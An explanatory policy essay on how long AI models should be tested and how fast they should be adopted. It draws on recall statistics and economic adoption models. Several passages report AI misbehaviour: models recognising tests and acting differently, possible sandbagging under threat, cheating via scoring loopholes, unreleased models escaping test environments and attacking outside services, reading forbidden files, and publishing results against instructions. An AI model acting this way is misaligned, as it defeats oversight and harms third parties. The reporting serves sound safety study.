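If a model goes through 3,000 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, according to what statisticians call the rule of three. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

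The number of trials testers can run depends on both time and access. If each trial takes an hour and their access lets them run 20 at once, day and night, they can complete 480 a day.

| Length of test | Trials | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures a day at 10 million uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 days | 1,440 | 1 in 480 | About 21,000 |
| 7 days | 3,360 | 1 in 1,120 | About 8,900 |
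| 28 days | 13,440 | 1 in 4,480 | About 2,200 |

A developer could get the same improvement without delaying release by letting testers run more tasks at once. When testers only need to repeat tasks, a tight cap on requests is therefore as harmful as a tight deadline.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, so a thousand rewordings of one question don't count as a thousand trials. It also helps little against deliberate misuse, because attackers don't choose requests at random. A safeguard that holds for 999,999 requests out of a million still fails if an attacker can find the remaining one and reuse it.

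### Models that recognise a test

A longer test doesn't help much if the model behaves differently in tests than in real use. This difference is called the evaluation gap, and one cause is models' growing ability to recognise tests, which Bengio and colleagues reported. If a model recognises half of 3,000 trials as tests and behaves better in those, only the other 1,500 are evidence of how it behaves in real use. Its failure rate could then be as high as 1 in 500, rather than 1 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, testers learn nothing about how it behaves unobserved.

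Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would do badly on purpose if it had a reason to. It told the model, in effect, that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered nearly everything correctly. But in 52 percent of the samples with this threat, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its behaviour, compared with none in the samples without the threat. This makes the result less reassuring, since the model may have answered correctly because it suspected a test. The threat was designed to raise the stakes, so the 52 percent figure is not an estimate of how often the model notices ordinary tests.

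Models also cheat on tests, which can make them look more capable than they are. In METR's tests, GPT-5.4 first appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers excluded successes that exploited a loophole in the task or its scoring, the figure fell to about 6 hours. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how METR treated cheating.

Developers' own safety tests may be less reliable if a model can recognise them as tests. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, and its monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks taken from real work should be harder to recognise as tests than invented ones, but OpenAI still lists the model's awareness of evaluation as a limitation of the results.

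Extra days of testing help somewhat, because people need time to read the model's reasoning, look for cheating and make tasks more realistic. But however long they have, they can't reproduce the full range of situations that millions of users will create.

### Risks that begin before release

Developers use new models themselves, often to write code and run experiments, before customers get them. A test in the last week before release comes too late to prevent harm during this earlier internal use. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad aims could already do damage during training or internal tests. In its report on GPT-5, METR similarly recommended that developers ideally evaluate some dangers before or during training.

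Events in 2026 strengthened this argument. In July, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and attacked outside services. Anthropic and the UK institute later reported similar but less complex incidents, according to the think tank IFP. Anthropic also disclosed an incident, which it rated as low severity, in which Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in an outside partner's test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Testing can therefore create danger as well as reduce it, and a longer test in an insecure environment gives the model more opportunities to escape. Chan doubts that tighter environments will be enough, because it is hard to build a secure environment for something much smarter than its builders.

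IFP worries that if AI speeds up research inside the leading companies, their internal models could get further ahead of their public ones. Tests tied to public release would cover a shrinking share of the risk.

Some commitments have begun to cover the period before release. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a legally non-binding White House accord to monitor their models during training and after deployment, and to have an outside auditor check their controls. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord doesn't specify what the auditors must test. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

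Earlier testing would also leave less to do just before release. If a developer uses a model internally for two months, evaluators could test it during that time and then need only a few days to check the final version. That would bring back something like the arrangement for GPT-4o.

Release is still an important checkpoint for other risks, because once a model is public, far more people can misuse it and firms begin to build it into their work. A model escaping during testing and a hospital relying on wrong answers are different problems, and a test for one won't prevent the other.

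### Tests by the firms that use the model

Most people encounter AI through a bank, news organisation or other company that uses a model built by someone else, as Miriam Vogel of the non-profit EqualAI told Axios. Those companies can test a model in their own setting for as long as they like, regardless of what the developer did. A brake maker, for example, could run a three-month trial of a model that the government had tested for three days.

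Very little is known about how much testing such firms do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* quotes customers who tried Fable 5 before its release, but Anthropic chose the quotations, and they describe how well the model performs, not how it fails. Public bodies may eventually publish more. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI is working with the government's buyers at the General Services Administration on ways to evaluate AI systems. The best-documented case so far is probably ECMWF's testing of its AI weather models before the 2026 upgrade.

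A firm may not know which model it is testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its safeguards refused some requests and sent others to an older, weaker model. Some also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would keep a copy for 30 days. The refusals and rerouting matter less to a firm that only wants to know whether the product does its job, since its staff will get the same mixture of answers in daily use. But the firm still can't assume that the developer's published scores describe the product it has bought.

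The brake maker's inspection system passes one dangerously cracked part in every 200,000 it examines. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high would take a trial of 600,000 parts in which the system passed no such part. That is nearly four months of one plant's production, and a person would have to recheck every part the system passed. OpenAI's last four models came out two to three months apart. If the inspection system's supplier switched to each new model at that pace, the maker would never finish testing one version before the next arrived.

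It could do much better by collecting cracked parts. Suppose one casting in 1,000 has a dangerous crack. To pass one cracked part in every 200,000 castings, the system would have to miss one crack in 200. Catching every crack in a test of 600 cracked castings would rule out a miss rate that high. No single plant is likely to have 600, so manufacturers would have to pool them. The set would have to include the kinds of crack that occur in production, photographed under the factory's own lighting. At the plant's normal speed of about 5,500 parts a day, the test would take less than three hours, so the maker could repeat it after every upgrade.

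## What does wide use reveal that testing misses, and does slow adoption protect society?

Some faults don't show up in testing, however long it lasts. Epic, a company that sells software for patient records, built a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospital use it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to one of the tool's inputs, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so the prescription was an excellent clue in old records. But in hospitals the tool had to give its warning before anyone wrote the prescription, and more testing on old records would not have exposed this mistake.

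### The argument for learning through release

OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing gradually more capable models and learning from the use of each how to make the next safer. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected AI to go suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, so it treated early systems with great caution and at first held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems and thinks people can learn from each one before the next arrives.

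According to this argument, release improves safety because real users try things that testers never thought of, and because society adjusts in small steps. For example, a school faced with a chatbot that writes passable essays can change how it sets homework before a much better one appears.

Both benefits depend on each model being only a small step beyond the last. If a new model can do something its predecessor could not do at all, experience with the predecessor gives little evidence of the danger. OpenAI accepts part of this, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also says it may limit a risky model to trusted users, or release tools the model has developed instead of the model itself.

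According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post subtly tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence could not exist before release for a fault that only wide use can reveal.

OpenAI's best recent example of learning from use is an internal one, described in its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A limited number of staff, under monitoring, used a model built to work alone for long periods. The model took unwanted actions that pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations,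 the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

OpenAI was evaluating its own work, and it gave no figures for the replay. The case is still good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss. But it supports releasing a model to a few people first, which is more cautious than releasing it to everyone and fixing problems as they appear.

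Even this limited use had an effect that OpenAI couldn't undo. The model was instructed to share its results from one contest only inside the company, but it posted them on a public site. Although OpenAI quickly closed the post, other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. This did little harm because the contest was about training a small language model efficiently, but if the method had been dangerous, closing the post would have been too late.

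Learning through release therefore works only if somebody notices the fault and reports it to people who can fix it, and if those people can reverse the change or at least stop further harm.

### Noticing and reporting faults

Wide use makes some faults obvious. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers evidently had not expected people to have. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market fall in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, new rules introduced curbs such as automatic halts. Social media has been much harder to learn from because researchers still disagree about which harms it causes. Even a well-meaning company would therefore struggle to know what to fix.

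In the brake factories, fifty plants together send out about 500 dangerously cracked parts a year. Suppose one in twenty causes a brake failure within a year, and investigators trace one in five of those failures to a crack the inspection system missed. That makes five traced failures a year across all fifty plants, or one per plant every ten years. A maker would reasonably treat its one case as bad luck, so only someone who collects reports from every plant could see the pattern.

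For most uses of AI, nobody systematically records failures. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, relies on news reports, so Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it contains what journalists found newsworthy. It might never include a cracked casting in one town.

New reporting laws may help with a different kind of event. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models within 72 hours. But developers can only report what they know about, and they may never hear that their customers' customers are missing slightly more cracks.

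### What recalls of medical devices show about early release

American medicine tracks AI products better than most industries do, with a list of authorised products and a public record of recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched the two in November 2024. Of 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared, 60 had been recalled at least once. There were 182 recalls in all, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors.

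Forty-three percent of the recalls came in the first 12 months after clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route. This figure could overstate how early recalls come, because many AI devices are new and any late recalls have not happened yet. The same problem makes recent research seem to reach patents quickly. But Lee and colleagues also used the Kaplan–Meier method, which corrects for it.

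| Time since clearance | Devices with a recall by then | Average added per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 3.4% | 3.4 points |
| 3 years | 6.5% | About 1.6 points |
| 5 years | 8.2% | About 0.9 points |

The first year is the riskiest, at roughly twice the rate of the next two years. Either the worst faults appear quickly once doctors use a device, or manufacturers watch new products more closely.

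Nearly all these devices reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not require a trial on patients. The older product may not have had a trial either, so successive generations of devices can reach the market without evidence from trials, as *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains.

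After adjusting for manufacturer type, clearance period and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Publicly listed companies made 53 percent of the devices but had 92 percent of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may press these companies to launch sooner. Another possibility is that listed companies sell to more hospitals, which gives more doctors a chance to notice a fault.

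The study can't show that faster release caused the recalls, because it did not measure development or testing time. Clinical validation takes time, so if it prevents recalls, haste could do harm by leading companies to skip it. But a company that skips validation may also be careless in other ways. The study also left out software updates that weren't labelled as recalls, which manufacturers can use to fix many faults. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the FDA was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

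A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between validation and recalls. It examined 903 devices, of which 43 had a recall, typically about 15 months after authorisation. In a simple comparison, 7.8 percent of devices without a clinical study had a recall, compared with 2.6 percent of those with one, which was similar to the earlier result. Most of this gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other differences. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9 percent without a clinical study and 3.7 percent with one, and the uncertainty around both estimates was much larger than the gap between them.

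Hardware seemed to matter more. Products that combined software with a physical device had a recall rate of 12.1 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for software alone. Some of these recalls may therefore have had nothing to do with AI. The two studies cover much the same devices, so the second checks the first study's method rather than adding new evidence.

### When going back is difficult

At the end of Lee and colleagues' study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. An unresolved recall doesn't necessarily mean that hospitals are still using a faulty product. But fixing a fault can take far longer than finding it, even when there is a regulator, a named manufacturer and a record of the fault.

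It takes longer still when a firm has reorganised around the system. Say the brake maker learns that its system misses one kind of crack. At 20 seconds a part, checking a day's output of 5,500 parts without the system takes about 31 hours of work, or four inspectors. If the firm kept four trained inspectors, it can switch the system off the same day. If it moved them all to other jobs, it has to stop the line or keep shipping parts that it knows may be dangerous while it trains new inspectors. Dependence can also discourage reporting, since a maker that can't do without the system has a reason not to look closely at its faults.

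A second difficulty arises when many firms use the same model. Suppose any model has a 2 percent chance each year of developing a serious fault. If all fifty brake plants use one model, there is a 2 percent chance that all fifty go wrong together. If they use ten models, with five plants on each, there is an 18 percent chance of at least one fault, but it will usually affect only five plants. The average number of plants affected is one a year in both cases, but car makers can still buy brakes elsewhere unless all fifty plants stop at once.

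Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. They use the comparison to argue against rules that would leave powerful AI to a few companies. But sharing a model also helps people learn about its faults, because fifty plants will notice a fault sooner than five would. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, one repair reaches all of them.

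An open-weight model can't be repaired this way. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it or delete the old one. A conscientious manufacturer will probably update, and may prefer a model that no supplier can change or withdraw. Someone using the model for fraud will keep whichever version works best. OpenAI's post advises developers who share a model's weights to consider how a malicious user could modify it, including by training it further.

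Open-weight release also makes misuse harder to notice, because the developer can't see what people do with the model on their own machines. But outside researchers can examine such a model more freely than one behind a paid service, so they may find faults that its developer missed. Finding faults helps most before release, when the developer can still decide to withhold the model.

### AI as normal technology

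In their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society may have time to deal with faults even if they are discovered slowly. They treat AI as "normal" in the sense that electricity was, and argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes would do the most harm. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as judging who might commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

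Driverless cars are another of their examples. A program can learn chess by playing itself millions of times in a few hours, but a car has to learn on roads with people on them, so developers could expand each trial only when the last one had gone well enough. The process took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to treat other important decisions the same way, giving AI minor work first and trusting it with more only if it does well. Regulators enforce some of this caution, as the FDA does for medical devices.

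The Census Bureau's finding that American firms use AI least in production and distribution fits this account fairly well. But firms are more likely to be cautious when mistakes hurt the firm itself. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that market forces did not make social media companies careful enough, and they expect the same with some uses of AI. They also give an example of haste in the public sector, a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

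They restated the argument in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, with the slogan "deployment is not diffusion". A developer can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but most of them may ignore it. Nearly a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. These figures are old, and business use of AI has grown quickly since.

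Narayanan and Kapoor also concede in the newsletter that people now have to decide about each new AI ability as soon as they hear of it, whereas early internet users had years to learn because computers were expensive and there were few websites. They also accept that their whole thesis may be wrong, and think this more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

### Who adopts quickly

*AI is not normal technology* disputes the inference that AI is a normal technology because its effects arrive gradually. Effects that are gradual at first could speed up later, so a slow start is weak evidence that AI will keep behaving like electricity. A more practical objection is that some users face few of the obstacles that slow a hospital or a factory.

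AI developers are the clearest case of fast adoption, since they can use a new model for their own research before release, without waiting for a supplier or retraining a workforce. For this reason, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, treats self-improving AI as central to his disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. They reply that a better design can't remove obstacles outside the laboratory, such as regulation and the need for experiments on people. That is a good reply about how soon AI will change hospitals, but it is less reassuring about accidents inside the laboratory, which can happen without any outside adoption.

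AI agents could also shorten the wait in ordinary firms. Electric motors raised productivity only after owners redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. An agent that can operate a firm's existing software, with an employee's permissions, may need much less redesign. An accounts department might hand over its invoices within weeks, and a later upgrade could let the same agent approve payments. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that agents are still less reliable than their abilities suggest, and that much of what they need to know about a firm isn't written down. Both points apply more to the brake maker's casting process than to its invoices.

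Attackers face the fewest obstacles to adopting AI. A criminal doesn't need approval from a safety committee, and may still profit if nine attempts out of ten fail. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute that replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but not about risk. They write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They therefore base their case for calm about misuse on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on resilience (a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it), rather than on slow adoption.

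### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Attackers had taken agent software meant for testing a company's own defences and used it to attack other people's systems, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. They ran it on cheap open models, or on other models they had bought access to from illegal resellers. Some organisations lost services and others had intruders in their systems.

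The attackers found weak passwords and systems that should not have been open to the internet. These are familiar kinds of flaw, but the attackers could now look for them faster, more cheaply and more persistently. Weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports rise in AI-driven attacks*. It adds that the rise coincided with the arrival of free attack-testing tools, so better models may not be the only cause.

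It is hard to say how large the rise was. The NCSC's latest annual figures, reported in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, show 1,831 reports of attacks, 80 of them nationally significant. But the figures cover attacks of every kind, in a year that ended on 31 August, just before the rise began. The NCSC also depends on victims noticing an attack and reporting it.

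Still, the episode counts against relying on slow adoption for protection. A small manufacturer that has never used AI can be harmed by it, and the caution that delays AI on its production line doesn't protect a remote-access system with an old password.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

A new ability usually appears first in one or two expensive models and becomes widely available later, as costs fall and other developers catch up. The time in between is an adaptation period, in which society can prepare. The policy researcher Helen Toner has written about this idea, as have Jamie Bernardi and colleagues in their work on societal adaptation to AI. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of widely available ones.

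Suppose a frontier model becomes able to break into an old type of computer system that many hospitals use. Attackers everywhere have the same ability six months later, but a hospital needs two years to replace its system.

| | Attackers have it (months after first appearance) | Hospital is ready | Months exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital starts at once | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| A restricted release delays the spread by three months | 9 | 24 | 15 |
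| Hospital works twice as fast | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Hospital hears of the danger only when attacks begin | 6 | 30 | 24 |

In this example, speeding up the hospital helps far more than slowing down the attackers. But early testing matters even when it delays nothing, as the last row shows, because the hospital can't start work until somebody has found the ability and told the hospital about it. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose most restrictions on releasing models, think that voluntary government evaluations before release could help by giving defenders more time. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders had a similar purpose.

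In May 2025 the NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes, and that a divide would grow between organisations that kept pace and those that fell behind (ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports the second forecast). Sixteen months later, attackers were getting in through weaknesses even more basic than missing fixes, because many organisations had not used that time to prepare.

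Money is one reason. "For decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap," said the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as quoted in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. By then the British government had already announced £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that will look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Politics is another reason, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, because resilience requires many agencies and thousands of organisations to act, while restricting AI companies takes only one decision.

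### Faster adoption by defenders

If attackers will have AI anyway, slow adoption by defenders increases the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defenders have an advantage with the same tools, because they can examine their own systems from the inside and fix flaws before anyone attacks them. Google, for example, has added language models to the automated tools it uses to find bugs in open-source software. Fist and colleagues likewise want any policy that slows dangerous AI research to leave the spread of existing AI alone, or preferably speed it up.

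Flaws still have to be fixed after they are found. A software company can often fix a bug and send the update to customers within days. To fix a scanner, a hospital may have to take it out of service, or may depend on a supplier that no longer exists. A hospital that has ignored a list of 50 known weaknesses for years will not become safer because an AI tool extends the list to 500. It needs staff, money and permission to switch equipment off so that the weaknesses can be fixed.

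AI adopted for other purposes can also give attackers a new way in. The NCSC's 2025 forecast warned that firms were connecting AI to their data, their computer systems and the technology that runs their physical equipment, and that attackers would exploit those connections, for example by hiding instructions in text that the AI reads. A brake maker is probably safer if it uses AI to check its network for weak passwords, but if it lets an AI agent read its suppliers' emails and change its production schedule, those suppliers, and anyone who breaks into their accounts, might be able to stop production.

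## How fast should a technology with uncertain harms be deployed?

All 50 brake plants could install the inspection system this year, or five could install it while the other 45 wait. The plants that wait lose whatever the system would have saved them. Waiting helps only if people learn more about the system in the meantime and can still act on what they learn. Since 2023, several economists have modeled this choice mathematically. Their answers differ, mostly because they assume different things about how society finds out that a technology is harmful.

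### When time reveals the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster strikes at a random moment, every sector using the technology suffers damage from then on, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

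Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the probability that one is coming. By Bayes' rule, μ falls at the speed λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would strike if one were coming. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that this speed does not depend on how many sectors use the technology, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in wide use.

In the simplest version, a sector should switch when

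Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Q_O and Q_N are the sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and ρ is society's discount rate. The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, η is the chance that a sector can't switch back, so μλη is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps it. The bracket is what a trapped sector loses for good, which is the old technology's future output plus any damage beyond the new technology's own output. Damage is δ times Q_N, so it grows as the technology improves.

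In the paper's numerical example, the chance of a disaster is 20 percent, its expected arrival is 20 years away, and half of the sectors would be trapped. A sector that switches in the first year has a 0.5 percent chance of being trapped that year (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5). But with a discount rate of 4 percent and growth of 2 percent, the old technology's future output is worth 50 times its current yearly output. Damage ranges from one to five times output across sectors, so the expected loss is at least a quarter of a year's output. While the estimated chance of disaster remains 20 percent, no sector should switch until the new technology is at least 25 percent better than the old one. With these numbers, the formula gives the best path for two technologies growing at 2.6 and 3.8 percent a year.

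| Quiet years | Belief that a disaster is coming | Sectors using the slower-growing technology | Sectors using the faster-growing technology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates, because more dangerous sectors can adopt the technology as the belief that it is harmful weakens. After the first two decades, the better technology should also spread more slowly, because its potential damage grows faster and most of its benefits lie far in the future. Delaying it by a few years gives up little compared with the large benefits lost by getting trapped.

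This result depends on the damage being large and growing as the technology improves. If the damage stays fixed, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024), faster progress calls for faster adoption. The same holds in the main paper for sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output. A model that writes software might well do more damage as it improves, because a better one could break into more systems. But a missed crack in a brake part does the same damage however good the inspection system is, so the result gives no reason to delay a better one.

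The delays are also long partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology is no better than the old one at first, so there is little to gain from switching early. If the new technology began 35 percent better, then by the same formula 45 percent of sectors would use the slower-growing technology after 20 years, instead of 3 percent.

### Firms that ignore harm to others

A firm deciding for itself would follow the same rule but count only the damage it expects to bear. A brake maker bears only part of the harm from a missed crack, so it installs the system earlier than it would if it bore all the harm.

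In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, firms bear only the square root of the damage, so if the damage is four times a sector's output, firms there count it as only twice output. After 30 years without a disaster, about 92 percent of sectors would be using the slower-growing technology, though 29 percent would be best for society.

Sectors might also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Disinformation made with AI could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so one of the most dangerous sectors could be among the first to adopt it. A uniform tax would slow every sector without changing the order. The ideal tax differs by sector and equals μλη times the damage that firms ignore, valued over the whole future. For the sector where the damage is four times output, the tax starts at 71 percent of the new technology's output and falls to 19 percent after 30 years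 without a disaster. Few governments could calculate such a tax, and even fewer could pass it. A simpler policy is to ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date, and Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some version of this ban always improves on leaving firms alone.

Firms are more careful about damage they bear themselves. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a company whose AI also exposes it to cyberattacks. Before special defences are worth buying, the best breadth of deployment is

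readiness + capability × (1 − severity of losses).

If the severity is above 1, the more capable a model is, the less widely the company should use it. This resembles Acemoglu and Lensman's paradox, except that here the company has a strong incentive to slow down even without a regulator.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms that ignore the harm they cause to others adopt a technology too quickly, and a subsidy would make them adopt it even faster. Firms that bear all the damage already adopt at the right time, so there is no reason in the model to subsidise them either. The case for a subsidy has to rest on benefits the model leaves out, such as what other firms learn from early adopters. A government that accepts the model could still subsidise AI for checking invoices but not AI for medical diagnosis.

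### When only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes the assumption that time alone is enough to learn about a technology's harms. If a harm shows up only when people use the technology, we can't learn about it by delaying use.

Suppose people start with a 20 percent belief that a technology is harmful, and a harmful technology would reveal itself at a rate of 0.1 a year. If μ₀ is the starting belief, Bayes' rule gives the belief after t quiet years as

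μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀).

When learning comes with time, λ is 0.1 whatever firms do. After ten quiet years, the belief is 0.2 × 0.368 / (0.2 × 0.368 + 0.8), or about 8 percent. When learning comes only from use, λ is multiplied by the share of full use the government allows. At a tenth of full use, the rate is 0.01 and the belief is still about 18 percent after ten quiet years. It would take 100 quiet years to reach 8 percent.

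Restricting use to a tenth of the full level lowers the chance that the technology proves harmful and does its first damage within the ten years, from about 13 percent to 2 percent. But someone who restricts use in order to learn whether the technology is safe will be almost as unsure at the end as at the start.

Gans's own model has two periods. In the first, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of firms that adopt, so full adoption reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful. Suppose that use is worth 1 in each period, that a harmful technology also does damage worth 4, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 35 percent expects to lose 0.4 in the first period (1 − 0.35 × 4). But the 65 percent chance that the technology proves harmless and earns another 1 in the second period is worth 0.585 today (0.65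 × 0.9). The total is positive (0.185), so even someone who expects a first-period loss should adopt fully, provided that everyone can stop if the technology proves harmful.

If nobody can stop, the damage continues into the second period and the expected total falls to −0.76. Partial adoption may still make sense for someone who thinks harm is less likely. At a 26 percent chance of harm, slightly under half of firms should adopt at first, although none should if there were nothing to learn. At 20 percent, about 69 percent should adopt at first, whereas all of them should if there were nothing to learn. Gans summarises how the chance to learn changes early adoption roughly as follows.

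| | Firms can go back | Firms can't go back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning from use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, often faster for a pessimist |
| Learning from time or laboratory tests | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Neither assumption fits every fault of an AI system. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when the thing being tested behaves the same way in use, as drugs and building materials mostly do, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to it. Before any plant depends on the inspection system, a test on 600 cracked castings could show how often it misses a crack, but no such test could have shown how students would study once they had chatbots.

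Gans's assumption that full use settles the question is also too generous, because people miss many of the harms that wide use causes. If they recognise one harmful effect in ten, full use for ten years leaves the belief at 18 percent, the same as a tenth of full use with perfect reporting. People therefore learn as much from better reporting as from wider use, and better reporting exposes fewer people. This is another reason for the brake plants to pool their reports.

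Gans's model gives some support for a subsidy. An early adopter bears the risk while everyone learns from the result, so firms acting alone will probably experiment too little. But the government would be paying for information, so it should limit grants to uses that firms can abandon and require recipients to report what goes wrong. A grant that requires only a receipt for the software would increase exposure to possible harms without providing that information.

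### A limited trial, then a decision

A small trial can reveal much of what wide use would. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer with one product and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release the product to everyone or to a limited number of users. In the second, it can use any information from the trial to decide whether to expand or withdraw the product.

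They assume that the first users provide the most information. If a trial of K users is certain to produce information, the chance that a smaller trial of n users does so is (n/K)^a, where a is less than 1. If a is one half and K is one million, 10,000 users give a 10 percent chance and 250,000 give a 50 percent chance. The harm done during the trial, by contrast, rises in proportion to the number of users.

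In this model, the best policy depends on how uncertain the regulator is about external harm. When uncertainty is low, the developer may release the product to everyone. When it is high, the regulator limits the size of the trial and then uses the results to approve or forbid wide release. Developers run trials even without regulation, but their trials are too large because they count little of the harm to others. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are more optimistic than the public.

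Because of that optimism, the usual economic remedy of making a firm pay for damage falls short. Suppose a product would earn its developer €5 million and might cause €100 million of damage. The regulator thinks the chance of damage is 10 percent, so it expects damage of €10 million and would rather the developer didn't release the product. The developer thinks the chance is 1 percent, so it expects to pay €1 million and releases it. A tax paid in advance could correct for this if the regulator knew what the developer believed. But pessimists would owe less tax, so every developer would have a reason to claim to be pessimistic. Liability works even less well if the firm would go bankrupt before paying for all the damage.

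Another paper by Gans, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), instead finds that making developers pay for harm after it occurs, particularly through liability, works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. The disagreement depends mainly on whether developers share the regulator's view of the risk and can afford to pay for the damage. A brake maker with a century of experience with recalls probably meets both conditions better than a start-up with a new kind of AI agent.

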